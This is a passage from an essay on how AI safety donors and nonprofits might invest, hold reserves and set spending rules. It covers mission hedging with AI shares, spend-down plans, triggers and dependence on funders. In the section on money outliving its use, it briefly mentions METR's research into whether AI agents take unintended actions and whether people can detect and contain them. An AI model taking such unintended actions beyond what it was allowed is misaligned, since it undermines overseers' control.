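The first term is the difference in average returns, multiplied by the average value of m. The second, a covariance, is positive if asset j tends to beat asset k when a dollar does more good. The foundation should keep moving money until the two terms sum to zero. Ordinary investors diversify to remove risks that affect only one company or industry, but a foundation may want to keep such a risk if the risk is tied to the foundation's mission.

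Roth Tran recommends mission hedging only to foundations with a specific cause, according to the American Economic Association. A university, for example, has little reason to hedge against climate change. AI safety looks like a better fit. The discussion of *A generalized strategy of mission hedging* lists it as one of the two most promising uses, partly because donors in the field are often sure of their cause. But a donor who later changes causes will be holding the wrong investments.

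### An example with fast and slow progress

Suppose a donor has $100M to give in three years and thinks fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. The figures below are invented.

| | Fast progress | Slow progress | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a diversified fund | $130M | $130M | $130M |
| Value of a fund of AI shares | $200M | $40M | $120M |
| Good done by a dollar | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

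Multiplying the fund's value by the good done by a dollar, and averaging the two cases, gives:

- Diversified fund: (130 × 2 + 130 × 1) / 2 = 195
- AI shares: (200 × 2 + 40 × 1) / 2 = 220

The AI shares do about 13% more good than the diversified fund, although they are worth $120M on average and the diversified fund is worth $130M. If a dollar did equal good in the fast and slow cases, the diversified fund would do more good. The two funds do equal good when a dollar does about 1.3 times as much good in the fast case as in the slow one.

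This calculation applies to a donor too small to affect how much good the next dollar does. A donor that provides most of a field's money should hedge less, because its own spending reduces the good each extra dollar does. If η is 1, so that doubling spending halves the good done by the last dollar, the best plan puts about a third of the fund in AI shares. The fund is then worth $154M if progress is fast and $99M if it is slow.

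### When money is worth less in the fast case

If a dollar does half as much good when progress is fast as when it is slow, the diversified fund comes out ahead, 97.5 to 70. A donor who expects this should choose investments that pay most if progress is slow, a strategy Dickens calls mission leveraging.

There are several reasons to expect donations to do more good if AI progress is slow. Fast progress may settle the outcome before the donor can sell the shares and make grants. It may also leave too little time for safety research to succeed, however much anyone spends. Forethought compared timelines and found that funding has the most leverage if automated AI research is closer to ten years away than two. Slow progress also gives investments longer to grow. When Dickens modeled a fund that compounds until transformative AI arrives, he found no reasonable inputs that favored moving the next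 dollar into a hedge.

Other donors' money matters too, because much of it is in AI shares and would grow at the same time, as Manifund pointed out. Suppose other donors give four times as much in the fast case as in the slow one, and η is 1. Their giving alone would then reduce the good that an extra dollar does to a quarter of what it does in the slow case. Greater urgency would have to increase the good that dollar does more than fivefold before AI shares beat the diversified fund.

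*When to diversify?* converts these effects into yearly returns. For an AI safety donor, AI shares are worth about 1% a year extra because they tend to pay off when money is more useful. Owning a risky company that makes up 30% of all donors' combined wealth costs about 10% a year, because its value rises and falls with other donors' wealth, leaving its owner with less to give when the field most needs money. Both figures are rough, and the range for the cost is 2% to 24%, but AI safety donors today resemble the second case more than the first.

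### Do AI shares rise with AI progress?

In 2022 Dickens looked for investments that had tracked AI progress. The yearly returns of chip stocks had a correlation of only 0.17 with improvement on AI benchmarks, barely more than the 0.15 for the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. He doubted that even a carefully chosen hedge could do better than 0.5. In his model the best size for the hedge, as a share of the fund, is:

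h = ρ × σ_p / (η × σ_h)

Here ρ is the correlation, σ_p is how much AI progress varies from year to year, and σ_h is how much the hedge's return varies. With a correlation of 0.3, a σ_p of 14% and a σ_h of 25%, the hedge should be about 17% of the fund if η is 1 and 8% if η is 2. This is in addition to any AI shares the donor would own anyway.

Dickens's overall estimate for a well-invested portfolio was 5–20%. But he found that donors who still have much of their wealth in a single stock would do more good by diversifying first. He was 70% confident that AI safety donors should not move their next dollar into a hedge. His comparison assumes the donor can borrow to buy more of the diversified portfolio, which many charity boards would refuse to do. He thinks investors who can't borrow should probably hedge a little.

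His stock data ended in 2021, when few listed companies depended mainly on AI, so the correlation may be higher now. But hedgers did badly in the autumn of 2026. Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, reports that Nvidia lost 47.5% of its value between October 6 and November 20, while the S&P 500 lost 11.6%. During those weeks, METR's report on Anthropic led forecasters to shorten their timelines. A donor who had bought Nvidia shares in early October to have more money if AI sped up would have lost about half their investment by November 20.

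Some of the causes were unrelated to the pace of AI, including a scandal at Nvidia and reports of an investigation into its accounting. Others fit the theory better. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months as data centre backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 fell 4.4% after voters in the midterm elections backed limits on data centers. Such limits would slow AI and give donors more time.

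Prices have kept swinging since. Anthropic traded at $112.71 on December 2, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain* (2026), up 29% from $87.64 in late November. Two days later the technology-heavy Nasdaq fell 2.36% after a report that Nvidia was delaying a quarterly filing, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026).

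### Do investors help the companies they fear?

When an AI safety donor buys AI shares on a stock exchange, the money goes to the previous owner, not the company. The purchase can still help the company by raising its share price, which makes it cheaper for the company to raise money. Critics compare donors who own AI shares to climate donors who own oil companies, but Roth Tran's review of the evidence suggests that the effect of share purchases on companies is small. In one model, environmentally minded investors must make up at least 20% of all investment in a polluting company before it switches to cleaner technology. *When to diversify?* uses an estimate that each dollar invested in an average listed US company adds about three cents to the company's size. At that rate, a $10M purchase would add about $300,000, and less at the largest companies.

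Buying new shares from a private company is harder to defend, because the company receives the money. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major AI safety donor, invested in Anthropic's first funding round. His policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. His giving grows with his wealth, and he thinks the world needs it more if AI advances faster, which is the case for mission hedging. He argues convincingly that Anthropic would have raised the money without him. But he accepts that having investors known to worry about AI may also have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, though he isn't sure.

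Owning shares in an AI company can also bias donors' judgment, because they gain when the company succeeds. A commenter on *AI stocks could crash* imagines a donor who would support a pause in AI development, but only after selling Anthropic stock for another tenfold gain. A reply suggests holding the shares in a donor-advised fund or foundation. This stops donors from spending the gains on themselves, but a foundation still has more to give away if the company does well, so its staff may hesitate to fund the company's critics. Wei Dai, a longtime participant in AI safety debates, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, partly because he feared it would bias him in the company's favor.

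The problem is worse for operating nonprofits. An evaluator that owned shares in a company it was testing would have a conflict of interest, and a group campaigning for limits on AI would find it harder to persuade lawmakers if it owned shares in AI companies. Nonprofits could also lose donors who object. Most foundations don't have to worry about losing donors. Roth Tran found that 64% of American private foundations received no donations in 2011.

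Avoiding AI companies completely is hard. A commenter on *Should I divest from AI* noted that Microsoft, Google and Nvidia alone made up more than 10% of the S&P 500, so anyone with an ordinary index fund owns some AI shares.

### Can the holder sell in time?

Tallinn says that the difficulty of selling his private shares greatly constrains his giving, and concedes that his policy doesn't work well if timelines are very short. In the example above, a donor who could sell only a quarter of the AI shares before the outcome was settled would have $50M to use in the fast case. The AI shares would then do 70 units of good, compared with 195 for the diversified fund. The donor would have to sell at least 88% of the shares in time to do better than the diversified fund.

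Anthropic's listing eases this problem only gradually. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) explains that employees and some other insiders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first trading day. Further releases bring the total to about 1.6 billion shares, or 12% of the company, by February 2. Each release may also push the price down. Shares in the chipmaker Cerebras fell sharply in the six months after its listing, according to The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*.

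Some shareholders choose to wait before selling. *Most donors get risk wrong* (Lewars, 2026) reports that Anthropic staff could sell some of their shares in April, but kept so many that buyers couldn't get the amount they wanted. Investors later valued the company at $965B, so keeping the shares paid off. But Lewars also cites a study of about 26,000 US stocks since 1926, which found that most returned less over their lifetimes than short-term government debt, and that 4% of companies accounted for the market's entire net gain.

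### Reserves and longer-term funds

An operating nonprofit that follows the logic of mission hedging should keep its reserve out of AI shares. The reserve is most useful when donations fall, and AI safety donations will probably fall when AI shares do. Lewars warns that a crash would cut most of the effective altruism movement's funding at once, when each dollar would do the most good.

Suppose a nonprofit spends $10M a year and receives $8M from donors whose wealth is in AI. If AI shares halve in value and donations halve with them, the nonprofit's yearly shortfall grows from $2M to $6M. A $10M reserve held in cash would cover this shortfall for 20 months. The same reserve held in AI shares would have shrunk to $5M and would last only 10 months.

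Money that a nonprofit needs within two years belongs in bank deposits and short-term government debt. If these earn four percentage points less than stocks, a $10M reserve gives up about $400,000 a year, a low price for ten more months of funding if markets crash. A charity that receives shares or cryptocurrency should quickly sell enough to pay for those two years. Waiting can lead to large losses, such as the Future of Life Institute's $150.8M investment loss in 2022.

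A donor or foundation with no payroll to meet can wait for prices to recover. It should still keep the grants it has promised for the next two years in safe assets, and can put the rest in a broad index fund. A donor who has no other AI wealth and thinks money will do more good if progress is fast could reasonably add about 10% in listed AI shares. Most of the field's new donors already have too much in AI. Anthropic's founders and many of its employees probably hold far more than Dickens's model recommends, and the OpenAI Foundation has nearly everything in one company. Even if they accept the case for hedging, they should sell some of their shares when they can.

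Short timelines also leave less of a fund to invest for long periods. The illustrative forecast used earlier gives a 50% chance that money stops mattering at the end of 2027. Under that forecast, a fund following Dickens's rule would spend 79% of its money by the end of 2028, leaving only about a fifth to invest for longer than two years.

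## How can an organization avoid both running out early and outlasting its purpose?

Whatever it invests in, a fund needs a rule for how fast to spend that works even though no one knows when transformative AI will arrive. The table compares three rules for a $100M fund that earns a 5% real return, pays out at the end of each year and receives no new gifts. Models with a constant hazard rate lead to rules like the third.

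| Rule | Arrival after 3 years | Arrival after 8 years | Arrival after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetual, $5M a year | $15M spent, $100M left | $40M spent, $100M left | $100M spent, $100M left |
| Five-year spend-down | $69M spent, $43M left | $115M spent, $0 left | $115M spent, $0 left |
| 20% of the balance each year | $53M spent, $59M left | $99M spent, $25M left | $127M spent, $3M left |

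If leftover money is worthless and every dollar spent before arrival does equal good, the perpetual fund is the worst of the three in every column. It would not overtake the 20% rule until year 26. The five-year plan spends about $16M more than the 20% rule if arrival takes three or eight years and about $12M less if it takes 20, so it is the better of the two unless the 20-year case has a probability of nearly 60% or more.

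Slow spending takes a long time to pay off in practice too. *Perpetuity or Bust*, a guide for foundation boards by Mintz and Hagle, two lawyers at the MacArthur Foundation, cites a study of hypothetical foundations from 1950 to 1998. In that study, a foundation that paid out 5% a year took 19 years to overtake the annual spending of one that paid out 6%.

The ranking can reverse if money is still useful after transformative AI arrives. The next table shows the best rule for each of two sets of probabilities, depending on how much good a leftover dollar does compared with one spent before arrival.

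| Chances of arrival after 3, 8 and 20 years | Five-year plan is best | 20% rule is best | Perpetual fund is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% | Below 65 cents | 65 to 68 cents | Above 68 cents |
| 20%, 30%, 50% | Below 19 cents | 19 to 49 cents | Above 49 cents |

MacAskill thinks a dollar given during the intelligence explosion could do more good than a dollar given today, while Mowshowitz thinks a dollar given then would do almost no good. They would therefore choose different spending rules even if they agreed on every date.

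Totals also don't show when the money is spent. If transformative AI arrives after eight years, the five-year fund spends nothing in the last three years, while the perpetual fund spends $15M and a fund following the 20% rule spends $22M. A funder who thinks the last years before arrival matter most should be wary of any plan that ends on a fixed date. But the 20% rule suits a grantmaker better than a research group. Spending under the rule falls from $21M in the first year to about $6M in the eighth, so a research group that followed it would be laying off staff almost every year.

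New gifts would change the comparison. Many foundations never receive any, but an operating nonprofit can spend down and then raise more. If a group on the five-year plan has an even chance of raising enough to keep spending $23M a year for all eight years, its expected spending over that period rises from $115M to $150M.

Kraus announced in *AI Policy Weekly #77* that the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress for strong AI safety laws, was closing after two years for lack of funding. In *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, a former staff member counts more than 400 meetings with congressional staff and describes an organization built mainly for future impact, whose growing relationships were supposed to matter at a critical moment. The former staff member blames the closure partly on hiring too quickly and partly on funders who set too high a bar for advocacy. A larger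 reserve would have let the organization maintain its relationships in Congress, but would also have let it put off dealing with its hiring mistakes. The staff member saved its internal documents for any successor, but a successor would have to rebuild the relationships from the beginning.

### When money outlives its use

Money can stop being useful to one organization while others could still use it well. This happens when somebody answers the organization's research question, or when AI companies take over its work. METR once prototyped a way for AI developers to strengthen their safeguards as their models become more capable, and many developers have since adopted policies based on it. A group endowed only to promote such policies would now have much less to do. METR had no such restriction, and it still measures what AI agents can do. It has also recently begun to study whether agents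 might take unintended actions and whether people could detect and contain them.

A donor's restrictions can prevent this kind of change. News From The States describes the foundation behind the Milton Hershey School in Pennsylvania, which spends about $90,000 on each of its 2,100 students and still has a surplus of more than $850M a year. Under the *cy pres* doctrine, courts generally let a charity change a donor's purpose only if the original one has become impossible or impractical, so the foundation can't simply give the surplus to nearby public schools. Courts have also been hard to predict. In 1963 the foundation got permission to spend $50M on a medical school, but in 1999 it couldn't get permission to spend $25M on a teacher training center. Dale (2017) imagines the March of Dimes still having to pay for better machines to treat polio patients after Salk's vaccine. A donor to AI safety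 can avoid this problem by naming a broad goal rather than a research method.

If AI takes over the research, money may become more useful because it can buy AI labor, while staff may become less useful unless they are needed to direct and check the work. Resolution argues that leading AI systems can already make nontrivial progress on alignment theory, and it plans to spend heavily on both computing and researchers. A small group whose specialty is losing value can also merge with a larger one, which keeps the team together without an endowment. According to *Regranting in 2026*, Timaeus started with $143,000 from regranters on Manifund in 2023 and eventually merged with Resolution.

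Leftover money loses its value for AI safety as a whole only once the outcome is settled. If that outcome is good, a charity with a broad enough purpose could still spend the money on something else.

Some organizations could remain useful long after AI can do most of their daily work. A company can use AI to test its own models, but governments and the public still need someone outside the company to tell them whether to trust the results. METR expects the world to need independent institutions that can analyze such evidence. Research that differs from the companies' own may also keep its value. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says such work would matter especially if today's dominant methods stop working as AI advances. A group that only does the same research as the companies, with less computing power, has much less reason to save for that period.

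### A reserve with a spend-down fund

A nonprofit that receives a windfall can keep a fixed reserve for its own costs and spend the rest by a deadline. Several nonprofits already have the first part of this design, a rule that limits the reserve. GiveWell says it does not want to build a large endowment. At least once a year, its board calculates how much GiveWell holds above its two-year target and votes to set the excess aside for grants. The vote is irrevocable, and the money can't go to GiveWell or its affiliates. After an unusual event such as a sale of assets, the board can take up to a year to decide.

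Giving What We Can's *Excess funding* sets a faster rule. If the organization's runway stays above two years for at least a month, it gives away the excess, and its board must approve amounts above $50,000. Neither policy sets a date by which the recipients must spend the money, so a donor with short timelines would want to add one.

Suppose a nonprofit whose regular donors cover its costs of $10M a year receives $100M. It keeps $20M as a two-year reserve and spends the other $80M over five years, or about $18.5M a year. If it uses that money to hire permanent staff, its costs rise to $28.5M a year and the reserve covers only about eight months. If it spends the money on grants and computing, which it can stop quickly, the reserve still covers two years. This design fails when the organization uses temporary money to take on permanent costs.

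A reserve exists for emergencies, so it can also fail if the board treats it as untouchable. GiveWell, for example, planned to return a donation connected to FTX out of its operating budget, and said that its reserves could cover the payment without harming its operations.

### Tying spending to forecasts or events

A board could link its payout rate to a forecast, for example by setting the rate at one divided by the median number of years until transformative AI. No AI safety funder seems to have published such a rule. Dickens comes closest, with his advice to recalculate before every gift.

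Under this rule, a $100M fund with a ten-year median would spend $10M in a year. If the median fell to three years, the fund would spend $33M. If the median then rose to six years, the fund would spend about $12M the year after. Two changes in a forecast would lead its grantees to triple their budgets and then lose nearly two thirds of that income within a year.

Many foundations avoid sudden changes in their grants by basing them on the average value of their assets over two or three years, and a board could average forecasts in a similar way. It might move its payout rate a third of the way toward the new target every six months. If the median forecast fell to three years, the rate would rise from 10% to 18% after six months and to 23% after a year. Gradual increases are easier on grantees, but by then a third of the forecast time would have passed. The board could move faster with grants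 for computing or short projects, which are easier to stop if the forecast changes again.

Foundations have recently made large changes in response to highly visible events. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the California Endowment and the Freedom Together Foundation doubled their payout rates to 10% in 2025, after the Trump administration cut federal programs. The California Endowment still plans to last forever, but its trustees accept that it may shrink, according to the Chronicle's *What Is More Urgent Than Today?* (2025).

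Boards can also agree in advance on *triggers*, events that will make them spend faster. The Patient Philanthropy Fund's trigger is vague: an extraordinary opportunity or need, which Founders Pledge gives no test for recognizing. The fund also has numerical thresholds, but they don't concern how much it gives. It will broaden its investments when it reaches $10M and separate from Founders Pledge when it reaches $100M, or after ten years if it has met Hoeijmakers's minimum of $10M by then.

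Mintz and Hagle suggest seven criteria for exceptional spending, including whether the problem is urgent, whether the foundation is well placed to help, and how much the extra spending would shrink its investments over five to ten years. They also want boards to rely on evidence rather than speculation. That is sensible for a cut in government funding, but it could be too demanding for AI. METR warns that events could move too quickly for people to respond once the danger is obvious. If the trigger for extra spending requires clear evidence of danger, the money may come too late to help, so a board with short timelines has to accept some false alarms.

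A numerical trigger can be just as hard to apply, even though it looks clearer. Suppose a board had decided in 2025 to release half its fund once AI progress at a leading company was twice as fast as before. METR's central estimate for Anthropic in November 2026 reached that level, but with a wide range around it. Directors who wanted to keep the money could have pointed to the low end of the range. The board would have needed to say beforehand whose estimate counted and whether the central figure was enough.

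If many funders choose the same trigger, they will all start looking for grants to make at once. Ten funds that each released $50M would add $500M, half of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. Triggers are therefore more useful if funders have already chosen recipients and agreed on what each would do with the money.

A trigger might also go off during a market crash. Mintz and Hagle note that several foundations, including MacArthur, issued bonds during the COVID-19 pandemic to pay for extra grants without having to sell investments after a large fall in prices. An AI safety foundation could borrow the same way if lenders were still willing.

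### Promises from funders

A funder can promise several years of support instead of an endowment. At a 5% real return, paying a nonprofit $10M a year forever takes $200M, but paying it for three years takes only about $27M. A funder could make seven such promises for the price of one endowment. Larger grants from Coefficient Giving already work this way, with two years of support for Redwood Research and three for Epoch AI.

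A funder may give less than it promised. Open Philanthropy tentatively committed $500M to GiveWell's recommendations for 2022, but GiveWell later told its donors that the figure had been cut to $350M. If a funder cut a $10M yearly grant by the same 30%, the nonprofit would be short $3M a year. A $10M reserve would cover that gap for more than three years, but it would last only one year if the funder left completely. A three-year promise and a one-year reserve together cost about $37M, less than a fifth as much as an endowment, and protect against most cuts but not against the loss of a sole funder.

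Good Ventures, the field's largest funder, won't last forever either. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Cari Tuna says she and Dustin Moskovitz are approaching a rate of giving that would spend down their fortune. GiveWell also reports that Good Ventures wants to spend its assets more quickly. Faster spending helps groups that need money now, but a nonprofit that expects to be needed in the 2040s can't assume Good Ventures will still have money to give.

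### A closing date with a vote to continue

The trustees of the Durfee Foundation in Los Angeles ask every two years whether to operate as a perpetual foundation for the next five years. If they agree to, they manage its money as though the foundation will last forever, even though they will soon reconsider. The foundation's president describes this practice in Exponent Philanthropy's *Perpetuity Doesn't Have to Be Forever*.

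Durfee continues unless its trustees choose a closing date. An AI safety organization could reverse this and close on a set date, such as the end of 2029, unless two thirds of its board votes to extend the deadline. This would put the burden of proof on those who want to keep the money. The vote could easily become a formality, though, because staff want to keep their jobs and directors seldom like to close an organization they helped build. Giving some votes to outsiders with no job at stake would help.

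A closing date can do harm, because researchers who may lose their jobs within a year will start looking for new ones. The board should vote at least a year before that date and set aside enough for severance pay. It also needs the power to spend faster between votes, because forecasts can change a lot in two years.

The Stupski Foundation used that kind of freedom when federal cuts hurt the communities it supports. It had decided in 2019 to close in 2029, and planned to spend about 25% of its remaining assets in 2025, but raised that to $57M, or 76%. That left about $18M, before investment returns, for its last four years. The Leon Levine Foundation, which has about $2B, plans to close in 50 years at the latest. Both examples suggest that a closing date works best as a deadline, with the board free to spend everything earlier.

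### Does independence require an endowment?

An organization with its own capital can criticize AI companies and large funders without risking its income. The Future of Life Institute says that part of Buterin's gift serves as an endowment for this reason. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains how dependence could do harm even if everybody is honest. People who worried about AI safety joined AI companies and became rich, and their donations may soon support the groups that are supposed to oversee those companies. If these groups depend on Anthropic's wealth, they become less able to conclude that Anthropic should face limits. Donors can have this effect without threatening anyone, by giving more to groups whose work fits their views.

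The post admits that this requires donors at Anthropic to think sufficiently alike. It predicts that over the next five years, Anthropic shares will provide more than 40% of funding for AI safety nonprofits, and groups that recommend binding limits on AI development will grow more slowly than the rest. It is too early to check either prediction. Slower growth would be weak evidence anyway, since donors might sincerely think that those groups do less good. But even a sincere judgment can leave a critic without money, which is enough reason for the critic to hold a larger reserve.

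METR protects its independence without an endowment. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It raises money from a wide range of foundations, individuals and pooled funds, and earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. Epoch AI instead discloses its ties to AI companies. Its *Our funding* lists paid work for Anthropic in 2024 and for xAI in 2025.

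An endowment would not solve some of METR's other problems. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* notes that METR can test unreleased models only because AI companies choose to let it, and METR relies on the same companies for large amounts of free computing. A company that disliked its findings could withdraw both, however large METR's endowment. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, says it also has to compete with the companies for staff who understand the latest safety research. More money would help METR hire them, but the money wouldn't have to come from an endowment.

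Capital also does not make an organization independent if the wrong people control it. The OpenAI Foundation is far richer than any other group in the field, yet its board largely overlaps with that of the company it is supposed to oversee. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* contrasts it with the California Endowment and other foundations created when nonprofit health insurers became businesses in the 1990s. Those foundations have boards separate from the companies. The Future of Life Institute refuses money from AI companies, but one of its five directors, Jaan Tallinn, invested in Anthropic. He takes part in the institute's decisions under the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors.

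Dependence on one large funder is harder to avoid. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a rough list compiled in mid-2026, projects that Coefficient Giving will provide $1B of about $1.8B in AI safety funding that year. The list counts some money twice and predates Anthropic's listing.

GiveWell limits its dependence on any one donor by capping each donor's share of its operating budget at 20%, according to GiveWell's *Unrestricted Fund*. An AI safety group with many donors could adopt the same cap, but the whole field couldn't, because Coefficient Giving's $1B would then require $4B from other donors, about five times the list's estimate of their giving. A 50% cap, which many grantees already want, would require $1B from others, a little more than the list's estimate. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* shows that one strong group can find several backers, which is easier than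 raising an endowment for it.

An organization also needs independence only for as long as its criticism can make a difference. An evaluator with costs of $10M a year would need $200M to be independent forever, but about $43M would cover all its costs for five years even if every donor left. On short timelines, the extra $157M would fund independence in years when it may no longer matter. On the expert panel's timelines, those years are likely to matter, but the evaluator would have time to find new donors. Evaluators and groups that campaign against AI companies therefore have a good reason to hold enough to cover three to five years of costs, more than MIRI's two-year target, and to publish a date by which they will spend or give away anything above that.
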